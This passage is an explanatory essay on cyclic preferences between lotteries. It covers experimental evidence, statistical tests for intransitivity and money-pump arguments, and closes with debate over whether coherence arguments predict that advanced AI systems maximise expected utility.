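This is at least one half exactly when c is at least as large as b. Against B she needs a to be at least as large as c, and against C she needs b to be at least as large as a. All three conditions hold only when a, b and c are equal. The *minimax winner*, a random mixture that no option beats more than half the time, is therefore the equal mixture of the three lotteries. It pays each whole number of pounds from 1 to 9 with probability 1/9.

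Every finite set of options has at least one minimax winner, by von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Munos and colleagues explain that two players who each try to win the comparison are playing a symmetric game, and that a minimax winner is an equilibrium strategy. Neither player can guarantee winning more than half the time, because the other could use the same mixture of options. The theorem applies to SSB preferences in general, so an agent that has cyclic preferences but can randomise still has a choice it likes at least as much as any alternative.

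However, the agent has to abide by the result of the random draw. If the draw assigns it lottery A, it would rather have C, and if it can switch, it is back in the cycle.

### Dominance holds one pair at a time

The most-probable-winner rule respects stochastic dominance between independent lotteries. Suppose X dominates Y, and let Y′ be an independent lottery with the same payouts and probabilities as Y. By symmetry, Y is as likely to beat Y′ as to lose to it. For every amount that Y′ might pay, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it and no more likely to fall short, so X does at least as well against Y′ as Y does. X does strictly better, because if these chances were all equal, X and Y would have the same distribution. Since Y′ has the same distribution as Y, P(X > Y) is greater than P(Y > X).

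This guarantee doesn't extend to a series of choices. Raising A's middle payout from £4 to £4.50 gives a new lottery, A+, which dominates A and which the agent prefers to A. But C still beats A+ with probability 5/9, B beats C, and A beats B. The agent would therefore willingly trade A+ for C, C for B, and B for A, and a trader could exploit this.

The guarantee also fails for lotteries that share their states. Adding 10p to every payout of E makes E dominate D, but D still pays more in states 2 and 3, so the agent prefers D.

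### Whether such preferences can be reasonable

Samuelson called the cycle of X, Y and Z a "fatal objection" to the most-probable-winner rule. He had discussed the rule because a colleague refused a single bet on a coin toss, with $200 to win and $100 to lose, but offered to take a hundred of them, which would almost surely leave him ahead. Samuelson replied that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must also refuse the series. Such a person weighs the small chance of losing thousands of dollars as well as the large chance of a gain.

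He also objected that the rule recommends a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49. Even someone who accepts cycles could reject the rule on this ground, because it ignores how much the agent stands to lose. Regret theory also permits cycles, but it takes the size of losses into account.

A related dispute concerns the *Kelly bettor*, named after John Kelly, who analysed the strategy in 1956. This bettor stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which also maximises the long-run growth rate. Fight Finance, a teaching website, gives an example from Samuelson in which each dollar staked becomes $2.70 or 30 cents with equal probability. The Kelly bettor stakes about 42% of wealth each time. After two rounds, this bettor has a 3/4 probability of being ahead of someone who stakes everything, and the probability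 approaches 1 as the rounds continue. The person who stakes everything still has the higher average wealth, because of rare but enormous winning runs. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, argues that almost certainly finishing ahead does not make a strategy the best one. Ross (1999) summarises the point as saying that convergence in probability is too weak to settle how people should behave. Samuelson later granted, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, that the Kelly bettor would beat him with probability approaching 1, but he kept to his own tastes for risk. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, counts a high median and quick progress to large goals among the strategy's merits, and very large bets among its faults. The Kelly bettor's own preferences don't cycle,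 since expected log wealth gives every strategy a single score.

Others have been less troubled by cycles. The statisticians Colin Blyth and John Pratt disagreed about them in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1972. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, cite Pratt for the view that cycles make it unreasonable to prefer the probable winner. They side instead with Blyth and with Bar-Hillel and Margalit.

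Bar-Hillel and Margalit start from majority voting. Few people call an electorate irrational when its majorities cycle, since majority rule has merits that may outweigh the inconvenience of cycles. They extend the point to a person who knows nothing about computers and prefers whichever of two models most of several consumer magazines rank higher. If the magazines' rankings conflict in certain ways, the buyer's preferences cycle too, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that every other method of combining rankings also has some flaw.

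The analogy is weaker for lotteries. Giving each voter one vote, however strongly they feel, treats people as equals, but states of the world have no claim to equal treatment. The same agent will live with whichever outcome occurs, so it has good reason to care that it would gain £1 in one state and lose £1000 in another.

A second defence appeals to differences too small to matter. Bar-Hillel and Margalit borrow an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which an employer values intelligence above experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. The employer therefore ignores gaps of less than three points and goes by experience instead. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 115, 117 and 119, and 7, 3 and 0 years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first, because their IQs differ by four points. The policy is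 easy to follow and sounds sensible. A more patient employer could avoid the cycle by combining both numbers into a single estimate of each candidate's likely performance. Bar-Hillel and Margalit claim only that removing a cycle is sometimes more trouble than living with it.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, makes a stronger claim with a similar case. Fred prefers a $4 plate of spaghetti to a $2 slice of pizza, and a $6 veal dish to the spaghetti, because each time the food is much better and the extra $2 hardly matters to him. But he prefers the pizza to the veal because a $4 difference does matter. Baumann thinks that Fred is not irrational and could not be more rational. He limits this defence to choices that involve at least two criteria, one of which is non-linear, as money is for Fred. With a single criterion, such as taste, he thinks a cycle would be irrational.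 It is unclear whether the defence covers A, B and C, which differ only in the money they pay. They could qualify if each state of the world counted as a separate criterion, and Baumann does mention that Fishburn used SSB utility to argue for rational cycles among gambles.

The most-probable-winner rule is easiest to defend in a real contest. Butler and Blavatskyy give an example, retold by Butler and Pogrebna, in which a reward goes to the broker whose portfolio does best over a year. The first portfolio yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million. The second yields $3 million for certain. The third yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. These follow Samuelson's pattern with p equal to 2/3, so the first beats the second and the second beats the third, each with probability 2/3, but the third beats the first with probability 5/9. A broker who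 chose correctly in the first two comparisons and relied on transitivity for the last would pick the first portfolio over the third, reducing her chance of the reward from 5/9 to 4/9.

She is right to choose in a cycle, and a defender of expected utility can accept that. She wants the reward, and the certain $3 million gives her a 1/3 chance of it against the first portfolio and a 2/3 chance against the third, so for her purposes it is a different option in each comparison. Her options have a consistent ranking when they are described by their chances of winning the reward. Someone who chooses alone and keeps whatever the lottery pays cannot defend a cycle this way. Nobody holds the rejected lottery, so beating it gains them nothing unless they care about the comparison for its own sake, as regret theory supposes.

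## People choosing between lotteries built to cycle

Butler and Pogrebna tested whether people choose in cycles when there is no contest to win and they simply keep what their lottery pays. They built 11 triples, or sets of three lotteries, and offered the lotteries in pairs to 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick. In Triple 4, which produced the most cycles, each lottery pays one of three amounts, in pounds, with equal probability:

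- X pays 15, 15 or 3
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5

The draws are independent. X beats Y with probability 2/3, and Y beats Z with probability 2/3. Z beats X with probability 5/9, because £27 beats every prize in X and £5 beats £3. Someone who follows the most-probable-winner rule therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This pattern is the *winner cycle*. The *reverse cycle* is Y over X, X over Z and Z over Y. Someone who maximises average money has the consistent ranking Z (£12.33), X (£11), Y (£10).

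The other triples follow the same plan. X usually pays a moderate sum, Y's payout is certain or nearly certain, and Z offers a small chance of a large payout. The most-probable-winner rule produces a cycle in eight of the 11 triples. In the other three, Triples 5, 8 and 9, Z's lower payout is no better than X's, so X beats Z more often than it loses, and the rule ranks the lotteries X, Y, Z. Triple 9 served as a control because it resembled the lotteries in older experiments.

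Each participant answered 33 pairwise questions in random order, with no option to answer "no preference", and then ranked the three lotteries in each triple. After an unrelated task, they did all of this again. They worked online, then came to the laboratory, where they drew one of their questions at random and played for cash the lottery they had chosen. Butler and Pogrebna displayed all three payouts even when they were equal, because in earlier experiments merging equal payouts had affected choices in ways that could look like cycles.

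### What the participants chose

Three pairwise answers can form eight patterns, of which six are consistent rankings and two are cycles. Participants' answers formed cycles 26.5% of the time, excluding the control. The rate ranged from 18% in two of the triples to 59% in Triple 4, and was 6% in the control. Every participant produced at least one cycle.

The average is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The repeated questions give better evidence. With 100 participants and ten triples, participants gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of these were cycles. Coin flips would have given about 31 repeated cycles. Butler and Pogrebna also found that the 51 participants who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20. The other 49 averaged 4.6, and coin flips would give 5. They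 concluded that most of the cycles reflected real preferences and not carelessness.

But most cycles ran opposite to the direction the most-probable-winner rule predicts. The reverse cycle made up 19% of all patterns and the winner cycle 7%. Of the 117 repeated cycles, 88 were reverse.

Butler and Pogrebna had partly expected this, because they gave Z the highest average and Y the lowest, as in experiments on *preference reversal*, where people often choose a likely small prize over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone values Z at £11 and X at £9 when she considers each alone, but picks X when choosing between them. She will take Z over a sure £10, the £10 over X, and X over Z, which is the reverse cycle.

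### Consistent people who look cyclic as a group

In Triple 4, participants chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5% of the time and X over Z 73% of the time. These majorities form a cycle, but they don't prove that any individual had cyclic preferences. Suppose three people each use a simple rule to rank the lotteries:

| What the person compares | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Median payout | X, Y, Z |
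| Lowest payout | Y, Z, X |
| Highest payout | Z, X, Y |

None of the three considers which lottery is more likely to win, yet their majorities form the winner cycle. An experimenter who pooled their answers might wrongly conclude that people follow the most-probable-winner rule.

Pooling can also hide cycles. Birnbaum imagines a group in which a third of the people have the winner cycle, a third have the reverse cycle and a third rank the lotteries in the order X, Y, Z. The two cycles cancel out, leaving two-thirds majorities for X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z. The group's pooled choices look transitive, although most of its members have cyclic preferences.

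### Weak stochastic transitivity and Tversky's experiment

Studying one person at a time doesn't remove the problem, because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Researchers have usually treated the more frequent choice as the true preference and checked for *weak stochastic transitivity*. This condition requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

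The best-known experiment of this kind, in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), used five gambles in which larger prizes had slightly lower chances of winning. Tversky expected people to take the larger prize when the difference in probability was small and the likelier gamble when it was large. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other questions in between. He concluded that people could show consistent and predictable intransitivity.

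In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one of the violations was significant. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) counted at least 110 later studies that still reported Tversky's result as demonstrating intransitivity or irrationality.

They also illustrate a more basic objection with a student who meets his supervisor three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). Over many meetings she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays.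 Her ranking is consistent on any given day but changes from day to day.

### The triangle inequality

The supervisor's choices come from a *mixture of orderings*, as in Block and Marschak's model of an agent with several rankings. Such a mixture can violate weak stochastic transitivity, but it still has limits. Write c(A, B) for the choice probability of A over B. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mixture of rankings

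c(A, B) + c(B, C) + c(C, A) ≤ 2

The same limit applies in the opposite direction. Researchers call this condition the *triangle inequality* because it is equivalent to c(A, C) ≤ c(A, B) + c(B, C), which resembles the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined.

The supervisor's three probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she passes. Suppose another supervisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Her choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but she picks C over A 30% of the time, so her sum is 2.1, which is more than any mixture of rankings can produce. Her choices also violate *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities, here 90%.

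Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data and found a statistically significant violation in only one of his eight participants. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and added a second set of money gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. One participant violated the triangle inequality significantly with both sets of money gambles, and nobody did with the other prizes. They concluded that there was little evidence that people have intransitive preferences.

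Their data also show why counting cycles isn't enough. One participant's answers to a set of money gambles contained 49 cycles out of a possible 100 but fitted a mixture of orderings perfectly. The participant who failed the test had only 29 cycles in one of the two sets. Coin flips would produce about 50 cycles, even though their choice probabilities add up to only 1.5, well within the limit.

Passing the test is weaker evidence for consistent preferences than failing it would be against a mixture of them. In Birnbaum's imaginary group, two-thirds of the people have cyclic preferences, yet the pooled choices satisfy the triangle inequality and both forms of stochastic transitivity.

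The pooled choices in Triple 4 do violate the triangle inequality, since 0.715 + 0.645 + 0.73 = 2.09, which is more than 2. The participants' rankings give another reason to doubt that a mixture of orderings explains these choices. If it did, the share of people who rank Y first could not exceed the share who choose Y over Z, because anyone who ranks Y first must prefer Y to Z. Butler and Pogrebna found that participants in Triple 4 ranked Y first 48.5% of the time but chose it over Z only 35.5% of the time.

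This comparison assumes that people draw on the same mixture of rankings in both tasks, but they may not, because seeing three lotteries together can change how people think about them. In Triple 4, participants chose Z over Y in 129 of 200 pairwise choices, but in 97 of those 129 cases the same person put Y above Z when ranking all three. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people focus on Z's £27 prize when comparing it with Y's guaranteed £10, but pay more attention to the probabilities when X is also on offer.

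### How random errors can look like cycles

Mistakes can also make people's choices violate the triangle inequality. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of someone who always prefers A to B and B to C. She answers wrongly 5% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 25% of the time when comparing A with C. Her probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are therefore 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15.

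If her errors are independent, her answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 23%. They form the opposite cycle only 0.2% of the time. This imbalance comes entirely from the different error rates, but an experimenter might take it as proof that the cycles are real.

Errors could produce even more cycles than this. Someone with the same preferences who never errs when comparing A with B or B with C, but guesses between A and C, will produce a cycle half the time. The 59% rate in Triple 4 is above this 50% limit. The rates in the other triples are well below it, so interpreting them requires an estimate of how often people make errors.

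### Asking each question twice

Repeating the questions helps separate errors from preferences. The woman in the example would produce her cycle again only 23% of the time, while someone with the same error rates whose preferences really formed that cycle would show it 68% of the time.

Birnbaum used this idea to reanalyse Butler and Pogrebna's data with a *true-and-error model*. The model assumes that each participant's true preferences follow one of the eight patterns and stay the same throughout the experiment. Different participants can have different patterns, including cycles. Each question has its own error rate, and errors are independent of one another. Birnbaum counted how many people gave each of the 64 combinations of first and second patterns, then found the error rates and the shares of the eight true patterns that best fitted those counts.

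The error rates come mainly from changed answers. If a question has error rate e, a participant answers it differently on the two occasions with probability

2e(1 − e)

because she must make an error on exactly one of them. This is true whichever option she prefers. In Triple 4, 37 of the 100 participants changed their answer about X and Y. An error rate of 25% would lead one to expect 37.5, and Birnbaum's estimate is 26%.

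The table gives his results for four triples in which the most-probable-winner rule predicts a cycle.

| Triple | X | Y | Z | Repeated the winner cycle | Repeated the reverse cycle | Estimated share with a true reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12, 12, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 20, 4, 4 | 7 people | 5 people | 9% |
| 4 | 15, 15, 3 | 10, 10, 10 | 27, 5, 5 | 0 | 26 | 51% |
| 7 | 9, 9, 3 | 6, 6, 6 | 16, 4, 4 | 0 | 12 | 34% |
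| 10 | 14, 14, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 21, 6, 6 | 0 | 17 | 38% |

Birnbaum considers the evidence for the reverse cycle convincing in Triples 4, 7 and 10. Across all 11 triples, he estimates that an average of 18% of participants truly had this cycle. The estimates are higher than the numbers of people who repeated it because a single error among the six answers would break the pattern. With the error rates he found for Triple 10, a person with a true reverse cycle would have only a 37% chance of showing it both times.

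The estimate for Triple 4 is the highest of the three but the least reliable. If people's true preferences don't change, about as many should move into a pattern as out of it. But 33 people gave the reverse cycle only the first time, and 13 only the second. The ranking task in between, which forced participants to put the lotteries in a consistent order, may have changed some people's preferences. The model also assigns a true winner cycle to 37% of participants in this triple, though nobody repeated it, and the confidence interval runs from 0 to 52%. The model fits Triples 7 and 10 much better, so the case for real cycles doesn't depend on Triple 4.

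### Hardly anyone follows the most-probable-winner rule

Birnbaum's reanalysis supports Butler and Pogrebna on the main point, that some people really do have cyclic preferences. It also shows that the most-probable-winner rule, which inspired the lotteries, does not explain those preferences. Someone who followed the rule would show the cycle it predicts in all eight triples where it predicts one, but nobody repeated that cycle in Triples 4, 7 or 10.

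The best evidence for the rule is in Triple 3, where Birnbaum estimates that 20% of participants had the winner cycle (confidence interval 6% to 32%). But he also finds a small, statistically significant share of winner cycles in Triple 8, where the rule predicts the ranking X, Y, Z. The most common true pattern there was the more cautious ranking Y, X, Z, which he attributes to 57% of participants.

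Regret theory might explain the reverse cycle, since it usually assumes that people exaggerate large differences. Birnbaum examined a version of the theory and found that whether it allows the cycle depends on how people match up the payouts. If the draws are independent, Z's £27 can coincide with X's £3. Someone who exaggerates large differences will give this possibility a lot of weight and so favour Z over X, which prevents the reverse cycle. The cycle can occur if people compare the payouts in the order listed, £27 with £15, £5 with £15, and £5 with £3. As far as Birnbaum could tell, Butler and Pogrebna always listed the payouts in the same order. Shuffling the payouts would test this explanation, because it would change the comparisons without changing the lotteries.

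### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preferences from noise. People tend to answer more slowly, and make more errors, when two options seem almost equally good. If someone usually chooses X over Y but is slow when she chooses Y, her choices of Y are probably errors.

Choice frequencies alone can mislead if the noise is skewed. A person might slightly favour Y at most moments but strongly favour X at others, so that she prefers X on average even though she chooses Y more often. Response times can reveal this because her quickest choices will be of X. The method then gives no conclusion about which she prefers.

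The method concludes that she prefers X if, for every time limit t,

c(X, Y) × F(t) ≥ c(Y, X) × G(t)

with a strict inequality for at least one t. Here F(t) is the share of her X choices that she makes within t seconds, and G(t) is the same for her Y choices. In other words, whatever the time limit, she must make at least as many X choices as Y choices within it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this identifies her preference under a wide range of assumptions about noise, as long as the noise averages out to zero and stronger momentary preferences produce faster answers.

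The result also covers people who switch between several utility functions. Each option has a single average utility across those functions, and the average utility difference between two options is the difference between their average utilities, so the average preferences cannot cycle.

They applied the method to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which people made the same choices between lotteries many times. For each participant, they looked at loops of options, such as three lotteries where A is compared with B, B with C, and C with A. In the larger experiment, the method identified every preference in 21% of the loops, and on average 19% of those loops were cycles. In the smaller one, the figures were 54% and 14%. The cycle figures are shares of loops, so they are not comparable with Birnbaum's estimate that 18% of people had a reverse cycle.

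The method confirmed only 19% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the larger experiment and 40% in the smaller one. The rest could be noise or real cycles.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that their results provide conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences. That may be too strong, because their proof applies to a person's true choice probabilities, and the smaller experiment estimated these from only 20 choices per pair. One participant in it chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60%. The response times met the condition for all three pairs, so this counts as a real cycle under their method. But someone who was indifferent between the $450 and $400 gambles would have about a 25% chance of choosing the $450 gamble at least 12 times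 out of 20.

If this participant's cycle is real, the most-probable-winner rule doesn't explain it, because the rule ranks these three gambles consistently, with the largest prize first. The participant twice gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance to get the money back. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the most common cycles in both experiments were of this kind, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs and then reverse them all in one step.

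## A trader who exploits a cycle

An agent with cyclic preferences will pay to move from one option to the next, and a trader can collect the payments. Suppose an agent that follows the most-probable-winner rule holds a ticket for lottery A, and a trader holds tickets for B and C. The draws are independent and take place after the last trade. The trader offers C for A plus a 90p fee. The agent accepts, because C is more likely to give the better outcome. The trader then offers B for C and finally A for B, charging 90p each time.

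| | Ticket | Fees so far | Possible payouts after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0 | 2, 4, 9 |
| First swap | C | 0.90 | 2.10, 4.10, 6.10 |
| Second swap | B | 1.80 | −0.80, 4.20, 6.20 |
| Third swap | A | 2.70 | −0.70, 1.30, 6.30 |

Each row beats the one above it with probability 5/9, as it would without fees. The original payouts are distinct whole numbers of pounds, so the higher one always wins by at least £1, and a 90p fee is too small to change which ticket pays more. Earlier fees don't matter because the agent has already paid them whichever ticket it holds next.

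After three swaps the agent has its original ticket back and is £2.70 poorer in every outcome. The trader has B and C back, has gained £2.70 and has taken no risk. They can repeat the swaps until the agent runs out of money.

This is a *money pump*. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, and gives the example of a stamp collector who keeps paying to swap the same three stamps. The usual conclusion is that cyclic preferences are irrational because they lead the agent to a result that is worse by its own standards. An agent that follows the most-probable-winner rule certainly prefers A to A less £2.70.

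### An agent that looks ahead

The agent in this example treats each trade as if it were the last. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance and that refusing any of them ends the series. It can then use *backward induction*, predicting its last choice first and working back.

The agent would accept the third offer, because A less £2.70 beats B less £1.80. If it accepted the second offer, it would therefore end up with A less £2.70, whereas if it refused, it would keep C less 90p. C less 90p beats A less £2.70 with probability 2/3, so the agent would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore leaves it with C less 90p, which beats A with probability 5/9, so the agent makes the first swap and then stops.

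The agent has paid 90p but has not suffered a sure loss, because its new ticket will probably pay more than A even after the fee. Its average payout has fallen from £5 to £4.10, which doesn't matter to an agent that follows this rule.

An agent with a plan can still be pumped. It could accept the first two offers intending to stop at B, and then find that it would rather pay another 90p for A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this *naive choice*, because the agent plans without considering whether it will stick to the plan. He agrees that foresight defeats the simple pump, and he thinks a convincing pump must work on an agent that knows all the offers in advance, since losing money to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational.

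### Pumps that work despite foresight

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that a persistent trader can exploit an agent that reasons backwards. The trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses, for three rounds in all. The swaps are the same as before, but in a simplified version only the one from B to A costs 90p.

In the last round the agent accepts whatever swap the trader offers, because each one gives it a ticket it prefers. Suppose it reaches the second round holding C. If it swaps C for B, it will then pay 90p for A. If it refuses, the trader will offer B again and the agent will accept. It prefers getting A for 90p to having B, so it swaps.

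If the agent refuses the first offer, it still holds A in the second round. If it then takes C, it will end up with B, and if it refuses again, it will end up with C. It prefers B, so it would take C. The choice in the first round is therefore between A less 90p and B. It prefers A less 90p, so it starts trading and ends up paying 90p for the ticket it already had, even though it foresaw every step.

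This reasoning has a weak point. To make its first choice, the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing the first offer, which its own reasoning says would be a mistake. An agent that had just made one mistake might expect to make more. If it no longer trusts its later choices, it can't work out what refusing would lead to, and the argument for accepting fails.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with what they call the *Upfront Money Pump*. The agent holds A and receives up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series:

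1. Pay 90p and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The agent would take C at the third offer. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, it is choosing between A minus 90p and B, and it chooses A minus 90p, which beats B with probability 5/9. So the agent pays 90p at the first offer, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three.

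This argument does not require the agent to trust itself after a mistake. Suppose a rational agent could reach the third offer. It would take C there, so turning down B at the second offer would have been a mistake. A rational agent that reached the second offer would therefore take B. But it prefers A less 90p to B, so refusing the first offer would also have been a mistake.

*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) described an earlier, similar problem in which the agent passes up a sure bonus. The Upfront Money Pump replaces the bonus at the end with a payment at the beginning.

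The trader can also raise the price by adding offers. The last offer is C for 90p, the one before it is B for £1.80, the one before that is A for £2.70, and so on back through the cycle. With 300 offers, the agent pays £270 at the first one, because it expects that refusing would leave it with B less £269.10. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version with one-cent steps that costs the agent more than a million dollars. Their version assumes that large losses don't change the agent's preferences between the options. This holds for the most-probable-winner rule, because subtracting the same sum from two tickets never changes which is more likely to win.

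Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) describes a money pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C and receives three offers: a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A plus a small payment. It prefers to accept each offer regardless of what it does about the others. If it accepts all three, it ends up with the goods it started with, minus the payment. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this pump works only if the goods come in units and the agent's desire for one more unit doesn't depend on how many it already has.

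### Remembering past trades

An agent can also avoid these pumps by being *backward-looking*, which means considering what it has already done or turned down. The pumps all assume that the agent considers only what it can still get. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions whether that assumption is reasonable.

An agent that remembers its past choices can avoid even the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose it never accepts a ticket that it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it refuses the first two offers, it will also refuse C at the third, because it has turned down B and prefers B to C. If it refuses the first offer, it will likewise refuse B at the second, because it has turned down A less 90p and prefers that to B. The agent therefore refuses the first offer, since doing so leaves it with A for free.

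The agent has to keep A at the third offer although it prefers C. An agent that resolves at the start to refuse everything has the same problem. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects such policies because only the options still open should matter to a choice. That principle is plausible for an agent that wants only the best available ticket, but an engineer could build a system that violates it. Such a system would still choose in a cycle if an experimenter offered it each pair separately and cleared its memory between offers.

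### Dropping a preference after a loop

A less cautious agent could trade until it notices it is losing money and then drop one of its preferences. After one loop it has its original ticket and £2.70 less, so it gives up its preference for C over A. It could also stop one swap earlier, keeping B instead of paying to get A back. Some writers call such an agent *unlosing*, because nobody can make it keep paying to go round the cycle indefinitely.

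An unlosing agent can still choose a dominated gamble. Suppose a trader gives it A, B or C with equal probability, then twice offers to swap its ticket for the one it prefers, charging 90p each time. If the agent starts with A, it moves to C and then B. If it starts with B, it moves to A and then C, and if it starts with C, it moves to B and then A. It never completes a loop, so nothing triggers the safeguard.

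After the two swaps, the agent is still equally likely to hold any of the three tickets, but it has paid £1.80. It could have had the same chance of each ticket for free by refusing both swaps. If the trader had asked it at the start to choose between a free random ticket and one costing £1.80, it would have taken the free one.

The agent could avoid this loss by dropping a preference before the first swap instead of after the last. It would then rank the tickets consistently, so avoiding the loss would no longer be a defence of cyclic preferences.

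### Preferences over whole histories

Paying to return to the starting point isn't always a loss. Someone who takes a taxi to the coast on Saturday and another home on Sunday ends up back home with less money, but she got the weekend by the sea that she wanted. An agent might likewise care about the whole course of events, not just the ticket it holds at the end.

An agent with cyclic preferences might object to "A less 90p when I could have kept A", prefer B to that, and so refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that if any detail can turn one outcome into two, every series of choices is consistent under some description. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same when a rational agent must be indifferent between them. He then has to show which differences a rational agent may care about, and a defender of cycles might disagree about some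 of them.

This defence hardly applies to lotteries A, B and C. They pay nothing until the draw, so an agent that cares only about money gains nothing by holding C for a few minutes on the way back to A. Regret theory is a harder case, because it assumes that people care about what they turned down.

### When no fee is small enough

A pump also needs an agent that will pay something for the ticket it prefers. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, another forum post, describes an agent that prefers A to B, but not by enough to pay even the smallest fee. A trader could try to lower the expected charge further by charging £1 with a tiny probability, but there may be a practical limit to how small a probability anyone can produce. The post concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among the options. However, the agent would go round the cycle for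 free, whereas an indifferent agent might not.

The most-probable-winner rule can produce this behaviour when ties are common. Suppose each of A, B and C pays out only if its own fair coin lands heads. There are now 36 equally likely cases for each pair. A beats B in 14 of them, loses in 13 and ties in the nine where both coins land tails. The agent still prefers A to B, and by the same count B to C and C to A. But if A costs even a penny, all nine ties become losses for A, and the agent prefers B.

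A trader can get round this by taking the fee out of the prizes. If each swap lowers the prizes on the agent's new ticket by a further 30p, two tickets still tie when both pay nothing, and every swap still looks attractive. After three swaps, the agent has A again, but each of its prizes is 90p lower.

### What the pump says about rationality and about behaviour

Gustafsson accepts that paying 90p at the first offer is a sensible response to what the agent expects to do later, and he places the fault in the agent's preferences. He also argues that it is irrelevant how likely the agent is to meet such a trader, because forcing the agent to pay for something it could have kept in even one possible situation is enough to make the preferences irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not rely on this step in their joint paper, which leaves open whether vulnerability to a money pump proves irrationality.

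Edward gives a case that makes the step look doubtful. A princess must marry one of two princes from a group of three, and decides to take whichever would probably win a boxing match between them. Each pair has fought ten times, and A has always beaten B, B has always beaten C, and C has always beaten A. Edward considers her preferences rational, given her criterion. A matchmaker could still charge her for each change of fiancé if she cared enough about the boxing to pay.

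But predicting how AI systems will behave does depend on whether anyone is likely to exploit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known argument that exploitation matters here. His Arbital article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins with someone who pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. This is a *dominated strategy*, because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better.

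The argument extends to exchange rates. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange and only five apples. If no consistent set of relative values can explain someone's trades, other trades would have left them with more of one fruit and no less of any other. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that avoids all such waste must act as if it had consistent utilities. He considers this a good reason to think about advanced AI in terms of expected utility.

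He adds that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But a powerful system may look consistent to people because its remaining mistakes are too subtle for them to detect.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objects to calling such results theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only agents that already satisfy their axioms. A money pump is supposed to show that an agent will satisfy an axiom, but it does so only with further assumptions that could be false. They fail for the agent that remembers what it turned down, which keeps its cyclic preferences without losing money.

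### Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects all three premises of a simple version of the argument: that a trader can exploit any agent that violates one of the axioms, that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable, and that knowing a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps to predict what it will do. Bales notes that Yudkowsky's own view is more nuanced than this version.

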